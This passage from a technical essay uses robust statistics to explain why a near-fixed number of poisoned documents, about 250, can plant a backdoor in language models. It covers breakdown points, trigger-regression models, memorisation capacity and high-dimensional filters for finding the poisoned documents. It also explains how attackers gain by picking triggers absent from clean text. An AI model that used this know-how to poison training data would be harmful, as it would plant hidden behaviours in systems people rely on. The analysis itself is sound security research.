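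These counts refer to documents that reach the training data. An attacker has to publish more, because some are lost during crawling, extraction and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracking whether planted text survives these steps and ends up in a training set. If one planted page in a hundred survived, an attacker would have to publish 25,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

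## Does classical breakdown theory predict that a fixed number is enough?

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to install a behaviour at every corpus size N, the breakdown point is at most 250/N, and the asymptotic breakdown point is zero.

A robust statistician would not find this surprising. The mean has an asymptotic breakdown point of zero, as do most standard methods that haven't been modified to withstand outliers. Language models learn by averaging gradients, so there was little reason to expect them to be more robust. But a breakdown point of zero is a weak prediction, because it doesn't imply that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant, let alone whether that number is one or a million. To predict the experimental result, the theory would have to yield a fixed number, preferably near 250, for an attacker who can only write ordinary text.

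### One point controls least squares

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x by a weighted sum α·x, and least squares chooses the weights α that minimise the sum of the squared errors. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves in one line that an attacker can set these weights to any values by adding a single example.

The proof uses the fact that the gradients of all the examples add up to zero at the minimum of the loss. With half the squared error as the loss, one example has the gradient (α·x − y)x. Suppose the attacker wants the weights α, and the gradients of the clean examples at α add up to G. The attacker then needs one example with gradient g = −G. The choice

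x = g, y = α·g − 1

works, because it makes α·x − y equal to 1 and the gradient equal to g. The total is now zero, and since this loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), a point with zero gradient is a minimum.

In an invented example with a single feature, the clean data follow y = 2x exactly and the squares of the feature values add up to 100. The attacker wants a slope of −5. At that slope the clean gradients add up to (−5 − 2) · 100 = −700, so the recipe gives x = 700 and y = −3,501. Refitting with this point included gives a slope of exactly −5. The attacker could also keep x at an ordinary value of 1 and set y to −705. As with the mean, one point is still enough when there is ten times as much clean data, but it has to be more extreme. At x = 1, y must now be −7,005.

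Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, state the same result in terms of shares. For least squares, an attacker can reach any target weights with any positive share of poisoned data.

### Classifiers are harder to steer

A language model is a classifier over tokens, so the values it has to predict are bounded. The simplest classifier is logistic regression, in which an example with features x has label 1 with probability σ(α·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Hoang claims the one-example result for logistic regression too, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) cites the claim as established.

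The claim is false for logistic regression. Hoang's poisoned example is x = g/σ(α·g) with label 0. Its gradient is σ(α·x)x, which equals g only if σ(α·x) = σ(α·g), and in general they differ. No other example repairs the proof, because whatever the label, the dot product of α with the example's gradient has the form t·σ(t), which is never below about −0.28. Intuitively, an example contributes almost nothing to the gradient once the model classifies it correctly and with confidence. If the dot products for the clean examples add up to 1, the attacker needs at least four poisoned examples to cancel them.

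Lu and colleagues turn this limit into a threshold. Let w be the target weights and g the average gradient of the clean examples at w. The attacker can reach w only if the number of poisoned examples per clean example is at least

τ = max( w·g / 0.28, 0 ).

w·g is the rate at which the loss on clean data would rise if all the weights grew in proportion. When it is negative, a more confident version of the target would have a lower loss on the clean data, and any positive share of poison is enough. When it is positive, the attacker needs a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean data, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the data set.

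The product w·g is positive for every target w that does worse on clean data than guessing. This is because the loss L is convex, so w·g is at least L(w) − L(0), where L(0) is the loss from giving every example a probability of one half, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. A target with an average clean loss of 1 therefore requires at least 1.1 poisoned examples for every clean one.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold τ on 200 points in four clusters, with target weights that misclassify everything. Their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only once the ratio of poisoned to clean examples passed τ. For image classifiers, they chose target weights that would lower accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points, and the thresholds were between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoned examples per clean one. Partial damage took far less poison. One target for a standard image-recognition network would have lowered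 its accuracy by 21.7 points, and poison amounting to 3% of the clean data already lowered it by 13.7.

With more than two classes, their theorem requires a lower ratio. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula divides by about 8.4 instead of 0.28, which makes the requirement 30 times weaker, but it is still a ratio rather than a fixed number.

### A fixed number of outliers can flatten a classifier

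The closest classical precedent for a constant poison count also concerns logistic regression, but with a different kind of failure. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, studied the standard way of fitting the model, which minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining does. Their model has p parameters, consisting of an intercept and p − 1 slopes, one for each feature. They proved that an adversary can drive all the slopes to zero by adding at most 2(p − 1) outliers, whatever the number n of clean observations. The breakdown point is therefore at most

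2(p − 1) / (n + 2(p − 1)),

which tends to zero as n grows. A model whose slopes are all zero gives every input the same probability, so it has learned nothing from the features.

The proof compares total losses. If the intercept and all the slopes are zero, each of the n + 2(p − 1) observations gets a probability of one half, so the total loss is D = (n + 2(p − 1)) · ln 2. No fit with a larger total loss can be the minimum. The adversary places two observations at the same point very far out along each feature's axis, one with label 0 and one with label 1.

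A fit's decision boundary is the line or plane on which the predicted probability is one half. If the slopes, taken together as a vector, are longer than some small number δ, there are two cases. In the first, the boundary passes far from one of the pairs, so the predicted probability there is close to zero or one. One of the pair's two observations has the opposite label, and the loss on that observation alone exceeds D. In the second, the boundary passes close to every pair, so it must be far from the original data. The fit then gives all the original observations the same label with near certainty. At least one of them has the other label, and the loss on that observation alone again exceeds D. Every fit with slopes longer than δ is therefore worse than the fit with no slopes. The adversary can make δ as small as they like by moving the pairs further out, so the slopes go to zero.

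The distance has to increase with the sample size. With two features and δ = 0.01, four outliers are enough for both 1,000 and a million clean observations, but the distance given by the proof rises from about 197,000 units to 196 million.

In practice, fewer outliers may be enough. Croux and colleagues added one observation, with the wrong label for its position, to a data set of 39 on whether blood vessels in the skin constricted after a breath. As they moved it further out, the estimated slopes fell from 5.2 and 4.6 towards zero, and the share of correct classifications approached 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

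When the slopes shrink to zero, the failure is hard to notice because the output looks like an ordinary finding that the features don't matter. The analyst can't detect the problem from the standard errors, as they could if an estimate went to infinity and its standard errors did too. In a simulation with 100 clean observations and 11 outliers, the average slopes fell from about 0.14 to 0.02, but the share of clean observations that the model classified correctly fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%.

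### Thirteen billion parameters

As in the poisoning result, the adversary in this theorem adds data without removing any, and the number of outliers needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. But it does depend on the number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the bound is about 26 billion outliers. Souly and colleagues trained their model of that size on 260 billion tokens, so if a document averages 1,000 tokens, the bound is about a hundred times the number of documents in the corpus.

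The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't contradict a threshold of 250, but it isn't useful at this scale. If the true number followed the bound, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter model, but 250 were enough for both. The damage also differs, because the outliers that Croux and colleagues study make the classifier useless for every input, while a backdoor leaves the model working normally until the trigger appears.

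### What counts as breakdown?

Croux and colleagues could only obtain their result by changing the definition. They also proved that added outliers can never push the estimate past every bound, so by the usual criterion this estimator doesn't break down at all. Replacing observations gives yet another answer. Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999), in *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, explain that the estimate is finite only if no line or plane separates the two labels. They counted how many observations one would have to remove before such a separation became possible. In a set of 189 births with ten features, used to predict low birth weight, the answer was five. An adversary who moves those five to suitable places sends any sensible estimator to infinity. For this one data set and one method of fitting, the definitions give:

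| What the adversary does | What counts as breakdown | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Adds observations | Estimate grows without limit | Never happens |
| Adds observations | Slopes shrink to zero | At most 20/209, or 9.6% |
| Replaces observations | Estimate grows without limit | 5/189, or 2.6% |

Davies and Gather argue that breakdown points support useful comparisons only among equivariant estimators. An estimator is equivariant if transforming the data transforms the estimate to match. For example, converting every temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit converts the average too. Their proof of an upper limit on breakdown points requires a transformation that can move every possible estimate arbitrarily far. Adding a constant does this for averages. In logistic regression, the natural transformations swap the two labels or shift and rescale the features, and all of them leave an estimate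 of zero unchanged. The proof therefore fails, and a rule that ignores the data and always returns zero is equivariant with a breakdown point of 1. They also construct a more sensible estimator for k features whose breakdown point is 1 − k/n, which is close to 1 in any large sample.

They knew of no proof, without equivariance, that all reasonable estimators have breakdown points below 1. Even with equivariance, they call the connection to breakdown points fragile. Language models seem to lack the kind of equivariance these proofs need, because the most obvious symmetry of text is renaming all the tokens, and renaming cannot move a probability arbitrarily far.

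Genton and Lucas (2005), in a discussion of *Breakdown and Groups*, proposed defining breakdown by whether the estimate still carries information about the clean data, rather than by whether it can be driven to infinity. Their main example is a series in which each value equals θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. A single enormous value drives the least-squares estimate of θ to zero, the middle of its range, and most people would agree that the estimate is then useless. Under their definition, an estimator has broken down if, with the outliers held fixed, different clean samples no longer lead to different estimates. The definition also handles the least-squares slope clipped to the interval from −n to n, which has a breakdown point of 1 under the usual definition. One extreme outlier moves the clipped slope to an end of the interval whatever the clean data are,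 so under the new definition it has broken down.

The formal version requires the set of possible estimates to shrink to zero length. In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather objected that computers store numbers with finite precision. Any estimator run on a computer therefore has only finitely many possible values. The set of those values already has zero length, so every estimator would count as broken.

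Despite this flaw, the underlying idea suits backdoors better than the alternatives. After the trigger, a poisoned model produces nonsense whatever its clean corpus contained, while its answers to other prompts still depend on that corpus. On this view, a model can break down for some inputs and not for others. Davies and Gather suggested in 2007 that two parameter values should count as far apart when the data they would produce are easy to tell apart. That would also make it possible to compare language models by what they write rather than by the size of their parameters.

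### Limited influence and the puzzle

A better definition does not remove the main difficulty, which is that the proofs for small numbers of outliers rely on extreme inputs. Peinemann and colleagues provide the most relevant recent case, because they prove that a single example can implant a backdoor in a linear classifier. Their attacker knows the size of the training set and some of the training settings but none of the individual examples. The poisoned example points in a random direction, and in a large data set its length has to exceed roughly

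n · τ · L,

where n is the number of training examples, L the greatest length of a clean example, and τ a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the poison. If τ is 0.1 and clean examples have length 1, for instance, the poison needs a length of about 1,000 among 10,000 examples and 100,000 among a million. They extend the result to neural networks, under further assumptions about the width of the network and the course of training. In experiments on real data sets, they found that much shorter poison also worked. Their theory makes one exception, for poison in a direction that the clean data do not use at all. For a linear classifier, the required length then no longer depends on n.

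Text gives an attacker little room for extreme values of this kind. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, and the model assigns it a probability between 0 and 1. Developers also commonly clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set length. Limits on both the features and the value to be predicted can stop even the one-example attack on linear regression. In the illustration above, an attacker who had to keep both x and y within the range of the clean data could not have reached a slope of −5 with a single point.

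Suppose, then, that no poisoned example's gradient can differ from the average clean gradient by more than some distance R. If m of N examples are poisoned, the average over all of them differs from the clean average by at most

mR/N.

To keep this shift the same size as the corpus grows, an attacker has to increase m in proportion to N, because the shift depends on the poisoned share. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, that share fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest. The greatest possible shift should have fallen by roughly the same factor, yet the backdoor worked about equally well at every size.

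Classical theory supports the same point even more strongly. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) considers estimates of a central value in which each observation's pull grows with its distance, up to a limit. These estimators have a breakdown point of one half. The further the bad observations drag the estimate, the more of the good ones pull back at full strength, so the bad ones cannot move it arbitrarily far while they are in the minority. An attacker therefore needs about half the sample when influence is limited, whereas one bad point is enough when it is unlimited. Poisoning with a few hundred ordinary documents among hundreds of millions fits neither case.

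*Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (Werner, 2022) tries to extend the theory to neural networks and reaches the opposite conclusion about limited influence. It defines the breakdown point as the smallest share of bad examples that can make a network's weights grow without limit during training. For networks that predict an unbounded number, Werner argues that one bad example is enough even with clipped gradients, because it pushes the weights by a constant amount at every step for as long as training continues.

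That argument leaves out the clean examples, whose gradients oppose the bad example's. A network reduced to a single constant output and trained with each example's gradient clipped is one of Huber's estimators, with a breakdown point of one half. Werner's conclusion is more plausible for a network flexible enough to fit the bad example without changing its other predictions. It also requires unlimited training. Werner rules out stopping early because a finite number of clipped steps cannot take the weights to infinity, so every network trained that way would count as robust. But pretraining has a finite number of steps, usually with clipped gradients, so under this definition a language model could hardly break down at all.

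The theory and the experiments therefore conflict. Proofs that a fixed number of bad examples is enough generally require each example's influence to grow with the data set. If that influence is limited, the attacker should need a fixed share of the data. Poisoned documents have limited influence, yet a nearly fixed number of them has been enough to implant the simplest backdoors in every corpus tested so far.

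The bound mR/N treats training as a single average over the corpus, whereas pretraining takes many small steps. A poisoned document's effect on the step that includes it depends on the batch size, not on N. But a larger corpus also adds clean steps that could undo that effect, so this alone does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. The exception that Peinemann and colleagues found is a more promising explanation, because clean data cannot counteract a change in a direction they never use.

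## Why can a few documents control one behaviour while the rest of the model stays intact?

A backdoor only has to change what a model does after the trigger appears, and clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, the 250 poisoned documents were a negligible share of the text but contained nearly all the examples of what follows the trigger.

Local contamination is the poisoned share of the documents that contain the trigger. If m poisoned documents and c clean ones contain it, the local contamination is m/(m + c). With 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, the contamination fraction ε is 0.000025% whatever the trigger is. The local contamination is 100% if no clean document contains the trigger, 20% if a thousand do, and 0.025% if a million do. Adding clean text always lowers ε, but it lowers the local contamination only if some of that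 text contains the trigger.

Classical regression theory already implies that the local count matters. Davies and Gather consider estimators that are equivariant in the sense that adding a linear function of the features to every y changes the fitted coefficients by exactly that function. They prove that an adversary can break any such estimator by replacing at most

(N − N_H + 1)/2

of the N points, rounded down, where N_H is the largest number of points whose features lie in a single hyperplane. To apply this to backdoors, as an illustration, give every document a feature that is 1 if it contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. All documents without the trigger lie in the hyperplane where this feature is 0. If 1,000 documents out of a billion contain the trigger, 500 replacements are enough, even against regression methods as robust as the median. Only an estimator that gives up equivariance,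 for example by limiting or shrinking its coefficients, can escape this cap.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives a similar result for classifiers that decide separately for each subpopulation of the data. If the N training examples come from k subpopulations, at most N/k poisoned examples are enough to change what such a classifier learns, with probability greater than one half. If k is fixed, N/k grows with N. But a larger corpus also covers more topics, and if k grows in proportion to N, N/k stays the same.

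### A regression with a trigger

The following model is an illustration and not a published result. Let y measure how strongly a document shows the implanted behaviour, with 0 for normal text and b for the full behaviour. The model adds an amount a to its prediction whenever the trigger is present. There are m poisoned examples with the trigger and y = b, c clean examples with the trigger and y = 0, and any number of clean examples without the trigger. Training also includes a penalty λa², which discourages large coefficients. The best a minimises

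m(a − b)² + c·a² + λa².

Setting the derivative to zero gives m(a − b) + ca + λa = 0, and therefore

a = mb / (m + c + λ).

The corpus size N does not appear, because a does not affect the predictions for documents without the trigger. The penalty is equivalent to adding λ clean documents that contain the trigger. With λ = 50 and c = 0, 250 poisoned documents give an effect of 0.83b in a corpus of any size.

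This explains how a fixed number of documents can be enough even when each has limited influence. Before training has moved a from zero, the poisoned documents contribute an amount proportional to mb/N to the average gradient. That contribution shrinks as the corpus grows, as the bound mR/N requires. But the rate at which an opposing gradient builds up as a moves is proportional to (m + c + λ)/N, so it shrinks just as fast. The final effect is the ratio of the two, so N cancels. In Huber's estimates of a central value, every clean observation counteracts the bad ones, whereas here only the penalty and the clean documents with the trigger do.

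If the trigger does occur in clean text, N returns through c. Half the full effect requires m = c + λ. For λ = 50 and a trigger found in one clean document in a million, this gives:

| Corpus size (documents) | Clean documents with the trigger | Poisoned documents for half effect | Same, if no clean document has the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 51 | 50 |
| 10 million | 10 | 60 | 50 |
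| 100 million | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 10,050 | 50 |

As the corpus grows from one million to ten million documents, the required number of poisoned documents rises by only 18%, which an experiment could easily mistake for a constant. Above a billion documents, the required number is almost proportional to the corpus size N. A near-constant count in small corpora therefore doesn't guarantee a near-constant count in large ones unless the trigger is absent from clean text.

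The penalty can have the same effect. The model above adds up the losses of all examples and keeps λ fixed. If a developer instead averages the losses and adds a fixed penalty κa², this corresponds to λ = κN, and for an unseen trigger the effect becomes

a = b · ε / (ε + κ),

which depends only on the contamination fraction. If λ is 50 for a million documents, it is 50,000 for a billion, and the effect of 250 poisoned documents falls from 0.83b to 0.005b.

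Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, analysed a similar model, a linear regression with a penalty in which a small share of one class carries an extra pattern. When the pattern is strong compared with the noise in the same direction, its effect on predictions rises steeply as soon as the share exceeds zero. They also trained image classifiers on data sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, after adding a pattern to a few images of one class and leaving their correct labels unchanged. With the strongest random pattern, one to three altered images were enough for the networks to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. On one data set of small colour photographs, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all their models, which were trained with up to 1,000 altered images.

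The effect also occurred with natural patterns. In another data set, the researchers removed all training photographs with a certain background, such as autumn scenery, then added ten with that background that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, this made the network significantly more likely to classify other objects against that background as that kind of object. As expected from the regression, stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, weakened the learned association but did not remove it.

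### Clean text confines the behaviour to the trigger

The model so far assumes that the poison can act only through the trigger. In reality, a poisoned document could also teach the model to show the behaviour all the time. To include this, let the prediction be u without the trigger and u + a with it, and let K clean documents lack the trigger. Training then minimises

m(u + a − b)² + K·u² + λ(u² + a²).

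At the minimum, u/a = λ/(K + λ). With no clean documents, the two coefficients are equal, so half of the implanted effect appears without the trigger. For m = 250 and λ = 50, the results are:

| Clean documents without the trigger | Effect without the trigger | Effect with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45b | 0.91b |
| 250 | 0.12b | 0.85b |
| 1,000 | 0.04b | 0.84b |
| 1 million | 0.00004b | 0.83b |

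Clean text almost eliminates the behaviour when the trigger is absent but barely weakens it when the trigger is present. This matches Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, in which backdoors often fired without the trigger when most examples were poisoned. The regression cannot fully explain Clarke and colleagues' hidden German trait, which did not appear without clean lists of numbers.

The same separation explains why ordinary tests miss a backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with a clean one on eight standard benchmarks, and accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. None of the benchmarks contained the trigger, so the expected difference is almost exactly zero in the regression.

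### One pass through the data

Pretraining usually shows a model each document about once and stops long before it reaches an exact minimum. Suppose each poisoned document closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between a and b. Starting from zero, the effect after m poisoned documents is

a = b · [1 − (1 − η)^m].

With η = 0.01, this is 0.63b after 100 documents and 0.92b after 250. Clean documents without the trigger have zero gradient with respect to a, so the number that come in between makes no difference.

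That changes if clean training slowly erodes the effect. Weight decay does so directly, because it shrinks every parameter slightly at every step. Suppose each training step reduces a by a fraction δ and the poisoned documents are evenly spread over S steps. When the loss between two poisoned documents is small, the effect settles near

b · ηm / (ηm + δS).

It now depends on m/S, the number of poisoned documents per step, so fixed shrinkage per step works like a penalty that grows with the corpus.

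As a rough illustration, suppose δ is 0.003%, η is still 0.01, and each batch has about two million tokens, as for Pythia. When trained on the standard amount of text, the smallest model in the 72-model study had a corpus of 12 billion tokens, in which 250 documents would produce an effect of 0.87b. The effect would be 0.41b in the largest model's corpus of 260 billion tokens, and only 0.02b in a corpus of 15 trillion. Souly and colleagues saw no such drop between their smallest and largest models. Either erosion is weaker in real models than these invented values imply, or the larger models made up for it by learning more from each document.

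How much a backdoor fades between poisoned documents also depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. Constant shrinkage removes the same proportion of the remaining effect every thousand steps. In the Pythia experiment, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so the effect weakened about as much between 100 and 1,000 clean steps as between 10 and 100. If this pattern held well beyond the roughly thousand steps measured, long gaps between poisoned documents would weaken a backdoor far less than they would under constant shrinkage.

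### Theorems about spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that for some learners, the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data. In one of their examples, an attacker takes spam messages, adds an inconspicuous mark, labels them "not spam" and puts them into a spam filter's training data. The attack succeeds if the filter still sorts ordinary mail correctly but lets marked spam through.

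Whether poisoned data can change one behaviour and leave the rest intact depends on the memorisation capacity, which measures how many unrelated rules the learner could store on top of its real task. Take a class of classifiers and one member that labels all clean data correctly. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs such that, whichever label we assign to each set, some classifier in the class gives the sets those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1.

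If the capacity is at least one for sets of marked inputs, an attack exists. It needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

(V + log(1/p)) / e,

where e is the share of marked inputs on which the attack may fail, p is the probability that the guarantee itself fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Clean data do not appear in this expression. The reason is that the learner in this theorem finds a classifier that fits every training example, including all the poisoned ones. Any classifier from the class that fits enough random marked examples will also give most new marked examples the same label, however many clean examples it fits as well. With a capacity of zero, no attack of this kind can succeed, and with a capacity of k, an attacker can implant k backdoors at once.

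For linear classifiers with d features, the capacity is at least d − s if the clean data occupy only s dimensions. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction is almost certain to work, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused. The capacity is zero if the clean data fill a convex region that spans all d dimensions. Other classifiers can have spare capacity even when the clean data cover every possible input. For example, this happens when the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner may switch labels more often along that interval than the true rule does.

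The theorem supports a constant count but doesn't explain a count as low as 250. Linear classifiers with 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001, so at a failure rate of 10% the expression gives about 10,000 examples, before an unspecified constant factor. For a model with billions of parameters, the result would probably exceed the number of documents in the corpus. The theorem also assumes two labels, a perfect rule for the clean data, and a learner that makes no training errors. Language models meet none of these conditions. For example, even a perfect model of text could not predict every next word.

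### Directions that clean data hardly use

Real data seldom leave a direction completely unused. In the regression above, the trigger need not be a feature that is either 0 or 1. If clean documents vary slightly in the trigger's direction, with a mean square of s² per document, the effect becomes

a = mb / (m + N·s² + λ).

A string found in one in a million clean documents corresponds to s² = 0.000001. An attacker therefore does best by choosing the direction in which clean data vary least.

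Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved this more generally in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their setting, an attacker shifts a fixed share ε of the inputs by a constant vector and gives them a chosen label. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's errors on both clean and shifted inputs are at most a constant multiple of a clean model's errors on clean inputs. For normally distributed data, the best direction for the shift is the one with the smallest variance, and the squared length of the shift has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from a million examples to a billion raises the required length by about 22%. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a shift of any length in that direction is enough.

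They also proved the latter result for generative models and tested it on a model that draws handwritten digits on request. They added an eleventh class label that no clean example used and paired it with altered pictures of sevens. The model learned to draw the altered sevens for that label and still drew the ordinary digits accurately.

All of these results hold the poisoned share fixed while N grows, so they don't show that a fixed number is enough. Wang and colleagues leave that question open, but one of their bounds suggests what the answer might depend on. Apart from a term for the overlap between clean and poisoned inputs, they limit the error on triggered inputs to the model's error on the whole poisoned data set, divided by ε. As an illustration, suppose the latter error shrinks like N^(−γ) and put ε = m/N. The bound is then proportional to

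N^(1 − γ) / m.

If γ = 1, as for many simple models with a fixed number of parameters, a constant m keeps the bound from growing. If γ = 1/2, m has to grow like the square root of N. For some very flexible methods with ten features, γ is 1/6, so m has to grow almost in proportion to N. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so an attack with fewer examples might still succeed.

They suspect that the learning method matters, and mention nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the most common label among the k most similar training examples. Suppose the poisoned examples are close together and far from the clean data. The nearest neighbours of a triggered input are then the poisoned examples, followed by clean ones. If the clean neighbours have a different label, the attacker needs slightly more than k/2 poisoned examples to outnumber them. Statisticians usually let k grow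 with the data. If k is the square root of N, the attacker needs about 500 examples in a data set of a million and 5,000 in one of 100 million, even though no clean example contains the trigger. Local contamination of 100% is therefore enough only if the learning method also lets a few examples determine its predictions.

### From one example to 250 documents

Peinemann and colleagues show that a single poisoned example can implant a backdoor in a linear model, even when it is a vanishing share of the training data. If the example lies in a direction that clean data don't use, its length only has to exceed 1/√C, where C is the weight that training gives to errors relative to the regularisation penalty. The proof splits the fitted coefficients into a part along the poisoned direction and a remainder. Only the remainder affects predictions on clean inputs, because those inputs have no component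 in the poisoned direction, and training fits the remainder as if the poison weren't there. The clean and poisoned models therefore make identical predictions on clean data. When the researchers added an unused feature to real data sets, the two models' predictions on 100 test examples matched to two decimal places.

The regression with a trigger shows how one example relates to 250. If the trigger feature has the value r instead of 1, the effect on a triggered input, with no clean occurrences, is

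b · m·r² / (m·r² + λ).

The poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples, m, and the trigger strength, r, only through the product m·r². One example with a trigger of strength 15.8 therefore has about the same effect as 250 examples with a trigger of strength 1. An attacker who writes text can't raise r much, so they need more poisoned examples.

The proofs also assume the attacker can strengthen the trigger when using the backdoor. With images, the attacker adds the poisoned pattern at several times its original strength. In one experiment, the added pattern was about four times as large as the largest clean image. The researchers don't claim that an input with such a strong trigger would escape detection, and there is no obvious way to strengthen a written phrase like this. For neural networks, the theorem also requires very wide layers, no constant terms, and weights that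 stay close to their random starting values.

### Predictions and tests

When clean text does not contain the trigger, the regression predicts a constant poison count. Souly and colleagues tested this case, and their results agree with the prediction over a 100-fold range of clean data in fine-tuning and a smaller range in pretraining. Their fine-tuning data always contained one refusal per poisoned example, but the regression suggests that this restriction hardly matters, because extra refusals without the trigger would mainly make the backdoor more precise. Varying only the number of refusals could test this.

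Each clean document that contains the trigger and shows normal behaviour after it should raise the number of poisoned documents required by one. Souly and colleagues' experiments cannot confirm this because their triggers were strings that rarely appear in ordinary text. A direct test would keep the model and corpus size fixed, insert a known number of clean documents containing the trigger, and measure how many poisoned documents are needed for a 50% success rate.

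In such a test, c should include only clean documents that show what to do in the situation where the backdoor acts. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to react to file paths containing a company's name far more readily than to a rare string, although clean text surely mentions the company more often. This is probably because most clean mentions of the company do not contradict the backdoor. A news article about the company, for example, does not show which command an agent should run when the name appears in a file path. The model also already knew the company's name, but it had to learn to recognise the rare string from the poisoned documents alone.

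The regression also predicts that varied behaviours need more poison. If a behaviour has ten independent parts and each document demonstrates only one, the attacker needs ten times as many documents. A long but fixed response should need no more documents than a short one, because every document demonstrates all of it. The evidence on this is mixed. Pallakonda and colleagues implanted a command that was always the same, yet it took far more examples than a change of language did. However, their trigger was a date, and the clean examples contained other dates, which probably made the trigger harder to isolate, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

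### Where transformers differ from the regression

The regression starts with a feature that detects the trigger. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has to build this detector from the tokens while learning what to do when it responds. A simple illustration is again to write the effect as a product, a = u·v, where u detects the trigger and v produces the behaviour. While u and v are small, both receive small gradients, so the effect grows at a rate proportional to its current size.

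Suppose the product starts at 0.001b and at first grows by 2% with each poisoned document. It reaches about 13% of b after 250 documents and 90% after about 455. If it starts at 0.01b instead, it reaches about 60% after 250 documents. The product therefore has a fairly sudden threshold and a strong dependence on the random starting values, while the plain regression has neither. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their experiments, where the random seed alone could decide whether a backdoor worked. The product also fits the hypothesis of Souly and colleagues that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

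If clean training between two poisoned documents shrinks the effect by more than the 2% that each document adds, the effect never builds up. The attacker then needs a minimum density of poisoned documents, and a fixed number will eventually fail as the corpus grows.

A transformer also has to represent a very large number of features in a limited number of dimensions, so the features overlap and probably no direction is completely unused. This overlap may be why the Pythia backdoors initially fired on strings that resembled the trigger, and it lets clean text weaken a backdoor. In the regression, the overlap corresponds to a small positive s², which makes no difference until N·s² is comparable to m + λ.

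The optimisers that most developers use make poisoning easier. Adam and similar methods divide each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. A parameter used only when the trigger appears has had gradients near zero, so it takes a step of roughly normal size even if the poisoned document is one of a thousand in its batch. Averaging over the batch then does little to dilute the poison's effect on that parameter. Few parameters are likely to be this specialised, apart from those that represent very rare tokens.

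It is also unclear how spare capacity changes with model size. *Fragile Giants* (2024) proposes that larger models are easier to poison because they memorise more and therefore treat each subpopulation more independently. This would explain why larger language models seem to need fewer poisoned documents. However, Yang and colleagues found that image classifiers with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily.

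## Can high-dimensional robust statistics find so few poisoned documents?

A backdoor is easiest to implant in a direction that clean data hardly use. This might also help a defender, because a statistical test could find the poisoned documents if they all stand out in the same direction. To run such a test, a defender turns each document into a list of d numbers, called its representation, usually taken from a hidden layer of a language model processing it. In a model with 13 billion parameters, d is around 5,000. The documents form a cloud of points in d dimensions, 250 of them poisoned.

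### Medians in many dimensions

The obvious way to extend the median to d dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate. With 10% contamination, the median of normal data can be wrong by 0.14 standard deviations. An adversary who places the outliers far out along the diagonal causes that error in every coordinate at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total error is 0.14 · √d, or 14 standard deviations in 10,000 dimensions. For a small contaminated fraction ε, the error is proportional to ε√d.

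The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be wrong by about ε√d, where ε is the fraction of outliers and d is the number of dimensions. The average of the points left after discarding those far from the rest can be wrong by as much. In standard normal data, a typical point lies about √d from the centre because d small deviations add up. A rule that discards distant points has to keep points at that distance, so an adversary can put all the outliers there, in one direction, and move the mean by about ε√d.

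Tukey proposed a median in 1975 that avoids this loss. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For normally distributed data, its error is proportional to ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time in general. The number of steps needed to check a fine enough grid of directions grows like 2^d, which is about 10^15 when d is 50. Kamath quotes Huber's complaint from 1997 that the robust regression methods then available seemed unusable even on a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

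### The filter

In 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala published an efficient algorithm whose error grows only with √(log d). In 10,000 dimensions, √(log d) is about 3, while √d is 100. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), first released in 2016, gives an algorithm whose error does not depend on d.

Their starting point is that a small group of outliers cannot move the mean far without also raising the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must on average lie δ/ε away in that direction. They therefore add at least

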